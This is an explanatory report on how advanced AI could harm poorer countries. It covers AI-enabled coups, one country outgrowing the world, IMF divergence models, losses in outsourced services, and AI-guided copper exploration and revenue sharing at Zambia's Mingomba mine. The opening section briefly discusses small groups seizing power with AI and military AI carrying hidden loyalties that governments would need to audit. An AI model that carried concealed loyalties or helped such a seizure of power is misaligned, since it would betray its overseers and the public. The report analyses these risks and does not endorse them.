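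3. A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons better than everybody else combined.

All three depend on AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and the first two also require armies or governments to adopt it. Forethought sees the greatest danger in the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and in the countries that build the technology.

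Others in the AI safety field expect such coups to come first in countries that use frontier AI without producing it. These countries would rely on American or Chinese models for their economies and armed forces, and could not change what the models do. An AI company's rules would mostly protect people in its own country. A foreign government or company that wanted minerals, customers or an ally could then help a small local group take power and ask for its reward afterwards. Once the method worked, somebody would use it elsewhere, eventually in rich countries too.

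The cited precedent is the 1954 coup in Guatemala, where the United Fruit Company, an American firm, was the largest landowner. In 1952 President Jacobo Árbenz began giving uncultivated land, much of it the company's, to poor farmers. The company lobbied in Washington, and in June 1954 the US Central Intelligence Agency organised a coup that removed him. Historians still dispute whether the company's interests mattered as much as fear of communism. But within days of Árbenz's fall, the US Justice Department sued the company for monopolising the banana trade. The case shows that a state may overthrow a foreign government whose policies hurt one of its firms, and that in the 1950s it could do so with a small rebel force, a few aircraft and radio propaganda.

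Outsiders have recently used armed force to gain access to other countries' resources, and they did not need advanced AI to do it. Since 2018, Russian mercenaries have protected the president of the Central African Republic, and companies linked to them have received gold and diamond concessions. In Venezuela, the United States removed a president and took control of the oil sales.

The claim about company rules has some support. In a 2026 dispute with the US Department of War, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. It did not ask for the same protection for people abroad, although its other condition, against fully autonomous weapons, applied everywhere. Such rules matter less if plotters can use an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run and modify. Open models make misuse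 harder to prevent, but they also weaken the argument about dependence, because they make it easier for a government to leave a supplier it distrusts.

Nobody has yet replaced an army's soldiers with loyal machines, in a poor country or anywhere else. Few people in the poorest countries use AI yet, and a plotter cannot take over a state through AI that the state does not use. Soldiers seized power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023 without help from AI. Better planning software adds little where a few hundred troops can already take the presidential palace. AI would matter more after a coup, when the new ruler has to watch his rivals and the officers who helped him.

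Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, audit it for hidden loyalties and make sure no one person controls too much of it. Poor countries would find this hard. A state that buys its drones on credit from a single ally has no laboratory to inspect them and little leverage to demand the code.

UNIDIR expected the first users of autonomous weapons to be those willing to try unreliable ones, rather than rich, cautious states, which gives some support to the prediction that poor countries will be the testing ground. Turkey's use of drones in Libya fits that description. Facial recognition spread in the opposite direction, with police in China buying it first and their suppliers then selling it abroad.

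## Whether rich countries could outgrow poor ones or stop needing them

A country that produced nearly all of the world's goods would not need drones or coups to get its way with poorer ones. The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) that the country leading in AI might reach that level of production without attacking anybody. He calls the argument speculative. He focuses mostly on the United States and China and treats poor countries only as part of the rest of the world.

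### How a lead could grow by itself

When two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grow by 2 percent a year, it will still be about eight times the size in a century.

Davidson thinks that AGI with capable robots could end this pattern. A company today can build another factory but not the people to staff it. If it could build the workers too, an economy could spend its output on more workers, whose output would pay for more workers again. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson represents this with the equation

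Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so doubling its output doubles its growth rate.

Suppose two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, neither trades with the other or copies its technology, and k is 1/3000. At first the larger bloc grows by 2 percent a year and the smaller by about 1.3 percent. After 45 years their outputs are:

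larger bloc: 60 / (1 − 60 × 45/3000) = 60 / 0.1 = 600

smaller bloc: 40 / (1 − 40 × 45/3000) = 40 / 0.4 = 100

The larger bloc's share of the total has risen from 60 to 86 percent. Most of the change comes late:

| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share | Larger bloc's yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 2% |
| 30 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 5% |
| 45 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 20% |
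| 49 | 3,000 | 115 | 96% | 100% |

In year 50 the larger bloc's output becomes infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can apply only before shortages of energy or materials slow growth. The smaller bloc's output nearly triples in 49 years, but its share of the world's output shrinks to almost nothing. A poor country that started at 2 and traded with nobody would reach only 2.06 after 45 years.

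The equation counts total output and ignores income per person. Under it, India would steadily pull away from Switzerland because India's economy is larger, though in the past size has not given countries such an advantage. Davidson expects size to matter more because robots could replace scarce workers. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

### Trade and copying

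The example assumes that the blocs have nothing to do with each other, whereas Davidson examines what happens when they interact. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow on its own, the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and, as the larger bloc, would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the United States' share to about 70 percent, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

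However, no country makes everything it needs. Without trade, American chipmakers would have to reinvent the machines they buy from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, but the leader would keep its share of world output and could still pull ahead. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. If output were doubling every year, a short setback might seem worth accepting.

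Another objection is that members of a winning bloc might refuse to shut others out because it would set a precedent for shutting them out later. If 51 people out of 100 equals can exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later exclude the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop them, since a shared ideology can hold allies together and a national government can prevent half its own economy from breaking away.

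He takes technology diffusion much more seriously. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which partly explains why Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American training methods. Rivals can train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and an engineer can buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

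The companies that own the technology also want to sell it. AI provides thinking, which is worth more when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the leading country. Davidson imagines an American AI instructing workers in a German factory as they build robots. Those robots would be in Germany, and so would the next generation they built. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid its companies' most profitable sales while Chinese competitors looked for customers. Davidson thinks that would take either a small group that had seized power and wanted to dominate the world, or an American-led bloc that extended its controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian rivals. He is unsure how well either could block copying.

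His argument is more reassuring for Germany than for Rwanda. Germany has factories, suppliers and engineers for an American AI to direct. A low-income country has workers and perhaps ore, but few machines, so fewer of the first robots would be built there. If robots then build more robots wherever they are, the early pattern lasts. The Forethought essay also leaves open whether American companies could buy up the world's factories. If they did, the output of factories in Germany would still appear in Germany's statistics, but much of the profit would go abroad.

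Davidson also thinks it possible, but unlikely, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need a temporary monopoly on the best AI, and its machines would have to reproduce very fast. If it started with $1 trillion worth of machines and doubled them every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. He estimated that machines would double once a year just after AGI, though he later added that faster doubling had become more plausible to him.

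Davidson also discusses resources that nobody owns yet, most of them in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 60 percent of world output took 60 percent of the energy and materials in the solar system, its share would not change, but it could keep that share permanently. Without such a claim, it would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up. Its share would grow only if the first to arrive could take nearly everything, and Davidson does not try to settle whether it could. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers materials that a company extracts there. Poor countries could lose their part of this wealth without anyone crossing their borders.

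### The invisibility hypothesis

A rich country can outgrow a poor one and still need it. The United States has a far larger economy than Vietnam and still buys Vietnamese shoes. Lechuga López and Lara ask what happens if rich countries also stop buying from poor ones.

In their invisibility hypothesis, Lechuga López and Lara expect that as AI takes over decisions on loans, insurance, contracts and government programmes, it will favour people it can verify. They call a person economically invisible when the systems making these decisions cannot observe or check that person's identity, income or work. A salaried clerk with a bank account and a tax number is "machine-legible", but a woman who sells tomatoes for cash is not. She could be refused a loan even before machines can do her job, and the refusal would leave her without a repayment record to show the next lender, making another refusal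 more likely.

The other idea is the worst of three futures that Lechuga López and Lara sketch for an economy with AGI. Colonial rulers needed people to cut cane and collect rubber, but an AGI economy might take poor countries' land and minerals without needing their people as workers or customers. In the best future, expert advice becomes cheap everywhere and birthplace stops mattering. They think the most likely outcome is a harsher version of the present, in which well-connected people in poor countries prosper along with the rich world and everybody else falls behind.

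They offer little evidence for any of this. They present international data on income per person, corruption and population, which show that most people live where incomes are low and institutions weak, and otherwise rely on other writers. They argue for the worst case without new data, and they do not measure whether AI lenders turn away more informal workers than human loan officers do.

Some evidence on lending points the other way. In Kenya, according to the World Bank, M-PESA used AI to score creditworthiness from mobile-money and airtime records, aiming to reach 18 million users who had no bank account. In India, machine learning on people's digital traces let lenders lend to more people. But in Bangladesh, an AI system using mobile-phone data was worse than traditional methods at identifying which households were poor enough for cash transfers. The hypothesis seems most plausible for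 people who leave few digital traces, and the World Bank warns that these often include women, informal workers and small farmers.

Colonial rulers also needed people less than the worst case assumes. Settlers in North America and Australia mostly wanted land, and they drove out or killed many of the people who lived on it. So people have been both excluded and deprived of their land before, without AGI.

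Economists usually argue that trade would continue even if one country were better at making everything, because that country would still gain by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest. While robots are scarce, for example, companies make more money using them to make chips and leaving people to sew shirts. This argument gets weaker as robots get cheaper, because trade can continue while wages fall too low to live on. If a company can build and run a sewing robot for 50 cents an hour, and the robot works as fast as a seamstress, nobody will pay her more than 50 cents an hour.

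People the world economy no longer needs could still grow food, build houses and trade with one another if they kept their land. But they would lose the imports that their exports used to pay for. That could be deadly in a country that imports its fuel, medicine and much of its food.

### Two ways to fall behind

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), by Cristian Alonso and four co-authors at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), models how poor countries could lose from AI even if the technology were available to everybody. The only basic difference between the model's rich country and its poor one is that the rich one gets more output from the same workers and machines. Its wages are therefore higher, so its companies have more reason to use robots.

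Suppose robots do 30 percent of the work in the rich country and 5 percent in the poor one, and each robot becomes twice as productive. Even before anyone buys a new machine, the amount of work done rises by 30 percent in the rich country and 5 percent in the poor one. Investors earn more where robots are common, so they move money there, which may leave the poor country with less investment than before. Its output can fall for some years in absolute terms.

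Alonso and his colleagues also considered a version with skilled and unskilled workers, in which robots replace the unskilled. Poor countries specialise in goods that take a lot of unskilled work, and better robots make those goods cheaper. If a country sells shirts at $10 each, it can buy a $30,000 tractor with 3,000 of them. If the price drops to $6, the same tractor takes 5,000 shirts. Economists call this a fall in the country's terms of trade, and it can leave a country poorer even if its factories run as before.

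Both results depend on robots being close substitutes for workers. If robots mainly helped workers to produce more, wages in poor countries could rise and investors would have less reason to leave. In the IMF model, the result also holds even though both countries can buy the same robots. So the spread of technology, which Davidson regards as the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest, would not be enough to protect a poor country. It would still use fewer robots than a rich one, as happened with many earlier technologies.

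Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz reach a similar conclusion less formally in *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, a summary of their research for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. They argue that AI takes away the advantage of cheap labour, and that it lets companies produce more with fewer natural resources, which hurts countries that depend on exporting them. AI also favours the best producer. A village's best cobbler can only mend so many shoes, so the second-best still has customers, but the best AI company can serve everybody at once. A government can tax the winners and pay the losers within its own country, but nobody has the power to do that when the winners live in California and the losers in Bangladesh.

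The argument depends on AI reducing the total demand for workers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the Industrial Revolution eventually increased it. Mechanised spinning raised a worker's output about 500-fold while requiring less skill, and wages rose in the end. They still treat a labour-saving AI revolution as a serious possibility, and recommend preparing for it as a household insures against fire.

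Their claim about natural resources conflicts with the LessWrong essay on AGI and war, whose case for conquest depends on minerals staying scarce. If AI reduces the need for minerals enough that their prices fall, other countries have less reason to invade a copper exporter, but its people have less to live on. If minerals become more valuable, the exporter gets richer, provided it can keep the income. We can't expect the prices of copper and fish to move together, so some exporters might gain while others lose.

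Later models add features that the IMF team left out. In *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026), the danger comes from barriers to investment rather than its free movement. AI depends on specialised equipment from a few countries, and when rival blocs restrict lending to and investment in each other, the gaps between countries in AI use, productivity and welfare can widen. Money can still pass between the blocs through some connector countries.

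*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models AI's effects within a country, based on Latin America. Formal companies use imported AI, while informal businesses use only labour, and each extra worker there adds less output than the last. Few formal workers replaced by AI can afford to stay unemployed, so they take informal work, such as driving a motorcycle taxi or selling phone credit, which lowers the earnings of everyone already doing it. Job losses in poor countries may therefore reduce incomes while barely raising the unemployment rate.

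The World Bank's estimates for the 2020s are much less dramatic than any of these scenarios. In its most optimistic case, AI raises potential growth (what an economy can sustain without overheating) from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in emerging and developing ones. Developing economies still grow faster, but their lead shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. Their output relative to the rich world's would double in about 25 years at the larger lead and about 55 years at the smaller one. These figures cover whole economies, not output per person, and they combine China and India with countries that are growing much more slowly, so some of the poorest may not catch up at all even if the average lead is 1.3 points.

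### Which jobs generative AI could do

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, can do a larger share of the work in rich countries than in poor ones. The World Bank (2026) estimates that it puts 4.5 percent of existing jobs in developing countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. The technology could make workers more productive in a further 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries and 18.7 percent in high-income ones.

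Indermit Gill's foreword to the same *World Development Report* gives a starker contrast, with less than a tenth of jobs open to automation in developing economies and more than a third in high-income ones. The first figure fits 4.5 percent, but the second is more than twice 14.2 percent. The most likely explanation is that the foreword counts every job in rich countries that AI affects, including those it would improve, since 14.2 and 18.7 add up to 32.9 percent, or about a third. By that count, the share in developing countries is 20.7 percent.

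Another possibility is that the foreword used a different cutoff. The bank treats about a quarter of all occupations as exposed to generative AI, while some researchers count every occupation above the median and so get larger shares. But a looser cutoff should also have raised the foreword's figure for improved jobs in developing countries, and that figure, one in six, matches the 16.2 percent. On a consistent count, rich countries have about three times the share of jobs at risk of automation and 1.6 times the share affected in any way.

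The estimates rest on scores for how well generative AI could do each of 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations. A job counts as at risk if AI could do nearly all of its tasks, as with a data-entry clerk. If AI could do only some of them, as with a teacher, the worker is more likely to keep the job and do it better. The scores measure what is technically possible, and an employer whose clerks earn $150 a month may still see no reason to replace them.

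Poor countries have a small share of jobs at risk from AI, but *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that they also lack much of the infrastructure that would let workers benefit from it. The estimates of jobs at risk also leave out robots, so they count work such as sewing garments as safe. The World Bank calculates that if AI also learned physical work, it could affect more than half of all jobs in developing countries by 2035, compared with 25 percent under moderate progress.

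A count of existing jobs also leaves out the jobs a country hoped to create. In Kenya, computing, finance and professional services provided only 2 percent of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19 percent of economic growth. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* reports that the Kenyan government now wants a million new jobs in outsourced services within five years. Many countries had seen digital services as a way to grow rich without building up factories first, and AI is automating that work faster than it is automating manual labour.

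### Outsourced services in 2025 and 2026

The largest measured loss so far is in freelance work, where clients post tasks such as translation or logo design on websites and people anywhere can bid for them. The World Bank, citing research by Betai and Chen (2026) in *Automation without Borders*, reports that the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries on one major platform fell by 39 percent in 2025. The fall was steepest in occupations AI can easily replace, which suggests AI was a main cause.

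Data from one platform are weak evidence about outsourcing as a whole. Clients may have moved to other websites, and a freelancer is far easier to drop than a call centre with a contract. Other studies have had different results. One found that AI could increase outsourcing by making foreign workers more productive, and another, on American trade in services, found no measurable effect.

Evidence from call centres is mostly about productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and beginners gained the most. The company would need 13 percent fewer agents to solve the same number of problems. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.3 million people, so a similar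 gain throughout the industry would mean about 170,000 fewer workers were needed if demand did not grow. Demand might well grow, because cheaper service attracts more clients. But the assistant in the study only advised human agents, whereas newer voice agents can hold the conversation themselves, so the study is a weak guide to their effect on the industry.

In data from 84 economies, job advertisements for the occupations AI could most easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries after the launch of ChatGPT. The drop in the other countries was much smaller and could have been chance. In South Asia, though, monthly listings for the white-collar jobs most open to replacement fell by about 20 percent. A separate analysis of nearly 200,000 firms there found that their total advertisements fell by 1.6 percent, with larger effects at multinationals and their suppliers than at purely local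 firms. In China, beginners and highly educated workers lost the most openings.

Together, these figures show a small loss of jobs, concentrated among young graduates in a few cities. These graduates can afford to wait longer for a good job than a farmer's son can, but they are also the group poor countries have the most trouble creating work for. Company layoff announcements would understate the loss because they leave out jobs that were never advertised.

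### Robots in rich countries and jobs in Mexico and Colombia

Economists can draw on a longer record for factory work, because American manufacturers have used industrial robots for decades. A car company that automates welding in Michigan may stop buying welded parts from Mexico, but it may also sell more cars and so buy more Mexican seats.

In a 2020 paper, the economist Marius Faber compared Mexican areas by how much their industries competed with American robots. Employment and exports both did markedly worse in the more exposed areas. Erhan Artuc, Luc Christiaensen and Hernan Winkler at the World Bank found a more mixed pattern from 2004 to 2014. One additional robot per thousand American workers, about twice the actual increase over that period, lowered growth in Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent. But total employment in the exposed areas did not fall, because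 factories cut jobs in areas where much of the work was easy to automate and added them in other areas.

In a similar study of Colombia, Adriana Kugler and her co-authors found that robot use in the United States reduced Colombian employment and earnings. The losses were largest for women, older workers and employees of smaller firms. In Spain, by contrast, Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb found that manufacturers that adopted robots later imported more from lower-income countries, because automation helped them expand.

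All these studies concern machines that repeat a fixed movement on a production line. These machines can weld and lift, but they are poor at handling soft cloth, which is one reason Bangladesh still has a garment industry. AI could let robots handle cloth and other irregular objects. If it does, the effects could reach countries that industrial robots have so far not affected, and those countries have fewer other industries to hire displaced workers than Mexico had.

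For now, the AI boom is also creating demand for goods that some developing countries make. Chips, servers and other goods used to build AI systems grew from about 13 percent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 percent by the end of 2025, and developing countries supplied about a third of those exports by value. The leading exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. None of these is a low-income country, and the poorest countries mostly supply the AI industry with ore.

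## AI in mining and how a mine's income is divided

A country earns income from ore only after someone finds it, pays to mine it and agrees with the government on how to divide the proceeds. Mining companies now use AI both to find ore and to mine it. The best-known example is Mingomba, a copper deposit in northern Zambia. KoBold Metals, a Californian company whose investors include Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos, owns 80 percent of it and broke ground for a mine there in April 2026. It is not quite accurate to credit KoBold's AI with discovering the deposit, as many articles do.

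### Choosing the next hole

Prospectors have already found most of the ore close to the surface. The rest is deeper, and only drilling can confirm it. KoBold's president, Josh Goldman, told the website Mining For Zambia that most of the ore at Mingomba is more than 1,200 metres down. One hole takes about three months and a million dollars when things go well, and fewer than half of the earlier holes had reached the target depth. Measuring a deposit takes dozens of holes, so a company that chooses its drilling sites well can save years.

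KoBold starts with records that geologists have made over the past century, including maps, soil analyses, airborne measurements of magnetism, and logs describing the rock in each drill hole. Much of this is on paper, in different units and coordinates, and KoBold's software converts it into one searchable database. In Congo, where the company is looking for lithium, its geologists carry tablets linked to an AI system that reads colonial-era drill logs, according to *KoBold's AI Is Reading Colonial-Era Drill Logs to Find Lithium* (Whitehead, 2026).

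Jef Caers, a Stanford earth scientist who helped develop the methods, describes the next steps in *The Mingomba High-Grade Copper Discovery*. Some programs look for rock that is unusual for its surroundings, without information on what a deposit looks like. Others learn from known deposits and score new places by how closely they resemble them. Because a region may have only a few dozen known deposits, these programs tend to favour places similar to those already found.

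The most original step is deciding where to drill. At Mingomba, geologists proposed several explanations of how ancient faults had shaped the deposit, and the team generated tens of thousands of three-dimensional models of the ground based on them. If 9,900 out of 10,000 models contain thick ore at one site, a hole there would probably rule out only 100 models. If only half do at another site, a hole there rules out about 5,000 whatever it hits. The program recommends the second site, discards the models that turn out wrong and chooses again. Explorers more often drill on a regular grid and rely on a single best estimate of what lies between the holes.

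People still propose the explanations, survey the ground and run the drills. Goldman rejects the idea that a machine simply turns data into a treasure map. Caers reports that about eight months of this planned drilling was enough to measure the richest part of Mingomba with confidence.

### What was already known at Mingomba

In 2023, KoBold's analysts in California watched "a subterranean fortune come into focus" on their screens, according to a New York Times story carried by The Japan Times (2024). Other companies had by then been drilling in the area for about seventy years. *Mingomba*, by the mining lawyer Kevin Lester, traces the chain of owners. Anglo American sank a shaft nearby in the 1960s, but it soon flooded. The South African company Anglovaal drilled into the deposit in the 1990s. Between 2019 and 2021, the geologists Jon Stacey and Elijah Mwelwa, working on a small budget,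 drilled four holes more than 1,500 metres deep and added about 50 million tonnes of ore to the estimate.

| Date | Company | Ore | Average copper content | Copper in the ore | Planned output per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Lubambe Copper Mine | 235 million tonnes | 3.65% | 8.5 million tonnes | 90,000 tonnes, later 160,000 |
| December 2022 | KoBold, on buying in | 247 million tonnes | 3.64% | 9 million tonnes | not given |
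| 2024 to 2026 | KoBold | no independent report | no independent report | no independent report | 300,000 tonnes or more |

The 2020 figures come from Engineering News' *Lubambe extension project, Zambia* and Mining Weekly's *Lubambe Copper advancing new Zambian copper mine*, and the 2022 figures from KoBold's own announcement, as reprinted in TechTrends' *Kobold Investing $150 Million To Explore Zambian Copper Using AI*. The ore is exceptionally rich compared with copper deposits under development, which average 0.39 percent. But KoBold bought into a known deposit of about nine million tonnes of copper rather than finding it with AI.

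KoBold's contribution came later. Mining Weekly's *KoBold starts work on Zambian copper mine* (2026), a Bloomberg report, credits the company with finding a previously unknown zone of highly concentrated copper. The company's 2022 announcement had already mentioned parts of the deposit with 5 percent copper or more, so the zone cannot have been a complete surprise. Planned output has nearly doubled since 2020. Lester notes that nobody has published an independent report on the resource under the industry's usual standards, although the New York Times saw a separate assessment that confirmed its scale.

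KoBold Metals' larger budget may explain much of the improvement. The company says it drilled 50,000 metres in 17 months, far more than Stacey and Mwelwa could afford. No comparison exists with a conventional team that had the same money and ground, so the effect of the AI cannot be separated from that of the budget. The AI probably helped KoBold measure a known deposit faster and place the mine better. Better placement may be worth more, because a shaft in the wrong place could spoil the whole investment, while even fifty saved holes would save only about $50 million on a mine that will cost more than $2.3 billion.

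### A mine's income

A host country receives money from a mine in several ways. The company owes a royalty, which is a share of the metal's value, even in years when it loses money. It also owes a profit tax on what remains after costs. If the state owns shares, it also receives dividends. The mine pays wages to local workers and buys food, transport, fuel and repairs from local suppliers.

A hypothetical mine has yearly sales of $1,000 million. Its yearly costs are $80 million for local wages, $170 million for local suppliers, $300 million for imported inputs, $60 million in royalties and $150 million in capital costs (equipment wear and loan interest). Profit tax is 30 percent, and the state owns 20 percent of the shares.

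profit = 1,000 − 80 − 170 − 300 − 60 − 150 = $240m

profit tax = 30% × 240 = $72m

state's dividends = 20% × (240 − 72) = $33.6m

government income = 60 + 72 + 33.6 = $165.6m

The foreign owners receive $134.4 million. Local workers, local suppliers and the government together get $415.6 million, or about 42 percent of sales. This share overstates what stays in the country, because many local suppliers are importers. For example, a Zambian company that sells the mine a Japanese tyre keeps only its margin.

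### What Zambia stands to receive

When KoBold invested in Mingomba in 2022, it took 52 percent of the project, according to Mining Technology. The private equity firm EMR Capital had 28 percent, and ZCCM-IH, a listed company that the Zambian government controls, had 20 percent. ZCCM-IH's *Mingomba Mining Ltd* now lists only two owners, KoBold with 80 percent and ZCCM-IH with 20 percent. ZCCM-IH is raising its stake to 25 percent, its chief executive told Reuters (Kumwenda-Mtambo, *Zambia state investment firm keen to boost stakes in mines*, 2026).

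ZCCM-IH paid only 25,000 kwacha, about $1,400 at the time, for its 20 percent stake in Mingomba. Under the terms described in ZCCM-IH's *Market Announcement-Mingomba* (2023), KoBold would pay for the first $35 million of exploration, and after that each shareholder would pay in proportion to its stake. If the same rule applied to construction, ZCCM-IH would have to pay $460 million of the cost of a $2.3 billion mine. Its stake in Kansanshi, one of Zambia's largest copper mines, has brought in $110 million since 2022. A state company that cannot pay its part usually borrows from its partners and repays them out of its dividends, or accepts a smaller share. In March 2026 KoBold was still paying for the project alone, according to Open Zambia's *KoBold Pushes Forward on Zambia's $2.5bn Mingomba Copper Mine*.

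The royalty is easier to estimate. IISD's *Country Profile Zambia* (2026) gives the rate for copper as 4 to 10 percent, depending on the price. Since 2023 each higher rate has applied only to the part of the price above a threshold, as with income tax brackets. At $10,000 a tonne the average rate is about 7 percent, so 300,000 tonnes a year would bring in roughly $210 million. At $13,000, about the price in 2026, it would bring in nearly $300 million. Zambia's government received about $2 billion from all mining in 2024. The $210 million would be about $9 a year for each of the country's 22.5 million people.

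Profit tax will arrive later and is harder to predict, partly because KoBold does not expect a final cost estimate until early 2027. Zambia lets mining companies carry losses forward for up to ten years, according to Chambers' *Corporate Tax 2026* (2026), but those losses can offset only half of a year's income, according to PwC's *Corporate* (2025). If Mingomba earned $800 million in a year and still had large past losses, it would pay 30 percent tax on $400 million, or $120 million. Dividends that mining companies pay are tax-free, according to IEA's *Tax Incentives and Exemptions in Zambia* (2025).

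None of this is due before production starts in the early 2030s. For now, Zambians get the exploration and construction work, and KoBold says it has over 250 Zambian employees and contractors. The 2020 plan for a smaller mine promised 3,500 jobs. In Semafor's *Zambia's AI mining hopes are raising familiar concerns* (2023), the mining analyst James Musonda complained that nobody had told Zambians what they would get in taxes and decent jobs. Zambians had reason to ask, since mining supplied 42 percent of government revenue in the first eight months of 2022, while more than half the population lived on less than $1.90 a day.

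### Profit that leaves before anybody taxes it

Transfer prices are the prices that companies in the same group charge each other. Suppose the owner of the invented mine also owns a foreign company that sells the mine spare parts and management services, and this company overcharges by $50 million a year. The mine's reported profit falls from $240 million to $190 million, although the mining itself hasn't changed. The government loses $15 million in tax and $7 million in dividends. The owner receives $28 million less from the mine but $50 million more through its other company, so it gains the $22 million the government loses, less any tax it pays abroad.

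Tax law in most countries requires companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. This is fairly easy to enforce for copper, which has a public market price. In 2020 Zambia's Supreme Court ordered Mopani Copper Mines to pay about $13 million in tax because it had sold copper too cheaply to its parent, the Swiss trader Glencore, more than ten years earlier.

The rule that companies must charge their own subsidiaries market prices will be harder to enforce for AI. KoBold said in 2022 that it does not license its technology or sell it as a service, and uses it only on projects in which it has a stake. If a company like that charged its own mine for the software, Zambian tax inspectors would have no outside price to compare. There is no sign that KoBold does this, but mines will use more software as they automate, and their owners will often supply it.

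### Driverless trucks

A driverless truck in an open pit uses satellite positioning to follow a digital map, and radar and lasers to detect obstacles. A central program assigns each truck its next load. Underground, where there is no satellite signal, machines navigate by the shape of the tunnel walls, and the mine closes those tunnels to people. Operators in a control room can supervise several machines at once. The machines keep working through shift changes and while the fumes from blasting clear.

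The best-known African example is Syama, an underground gold mine in southern Mali. Its owner, the Australian-founded Resolute Mining, announced in 2018 that it would automate the mine with the Swedish manufacturer Sandvik. According to iAfrica, in 2026 Syama was still "advancing toward" becoming the world's first fully autonomous underground gold mine, with driverless haulage and drilling. The same article cites industry figures of up to 30 percent higher productivity from driverless trucks and up to 80 percent fewer accidents, but these are best cases rather than averages, and they do not come from Syama.

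Most of the results that companies have reported from regular operation come from Australia. Rio Tinto said in 2017 that each of its driverless trucks in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region, had worked about 700 hours more in 2016 than a truck with a driver, at about 15 percent lower cost. Mining employment in Western Australia has grown since the first driverless trucks arrived in 2008, because the mines expanded greatly. Mine drivers in Mali earn a fraction of Australian pay, so a mine there would save less on wages, and its owner would gain mainly from longer operating hours for its trucks and fewer accidents.

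Suppose automation does halve the wages at the invented mine. The outcome depends on what the machines cost:

| $ million a year | Before | Wages halved at no extra cost | Wages halved, $25m more for imported machines and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local workers | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Local suppliers | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Government | 165.6 | 183.2 | 172.2 |
| Foreign owners | 134.4 | 156.8 | 142.8 |
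| Foreign suppliers | 300 | 300 | 325 |
| Capital costs | 150 | 150 | 150 |

With no extra cost, the workers lose $40 million, the government gains $17.6 million and the foreign owners gain $22.4 million. For every dollar the mine saves, 30 cents go to tax and 14 cents to the state's shares. The government could not fully compensate the workers even if it gave them its whole gain. It may also lose income tax on their wages, which the table leaves out. At a rate of 20 percent, that loss would cut its gain by $8 million, to $9.6 million.

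If the country had granted the mine a tax holiday and owned no shares, the government would gain nothing and the owners would keep the entire $40 million. ZCCM-IH is moving partly in that direction. At Kansanshi it now takes 3.1 percent of revenue instead of dividends, and it wants the same arrangement at other mines, because revenue is predictable and rising costs do not reduce it. Because its payments would not depend on costs, the state company would get no share of any savings from AI, although the government would still collect profit tax on them.

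Research on automation and mining jobs consists largely of forecasts. In *Mining a Mirage?* (2016), Aaron Cosbey and his colleagues argued that automation undermines the usual bargain, in which a country accepts a foreign mine partly for the jobs and local contracts. Mining Focus Africa's *Artificial Intelligence Set To Transform Africa's Mining Industry And Cut Global Costs* (2026) reports a forecast that AI could save the world's mining companies $290–390 billion a year by 2035. There is almost no measured evidence on who gains from AI-run mines in developing countries. Researchers have yet to track the incomes of workers, suppliers and the state before and after such a mine automated, partly because there are few to study. Mining Weekly's *KoBold Metals*, a page of news summaries, includes a 2025 report that African mines still lag behind European and North American ones even in ordinary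 mechanisation.

### Who gains near a mine

Economists know more about conventional mines. Fernando Aragón and Juan Pablo Rud (2013) studied Yanacocha, a large gold mine in the Peruvian Andes, using household surveys from 1997 to 2006. The mine's spending on local workers and suppliers grew, partly because the company adopted a policy of buying more locally. When that spending rose by 10 percent, real incomes within 100 kilometres of the nearby city of Cajamarca rose by about 1.7 percent compared with those further away. Farmers and unskilled workers with no job at the mine gained too, because miners and contractors bought food and services from them.

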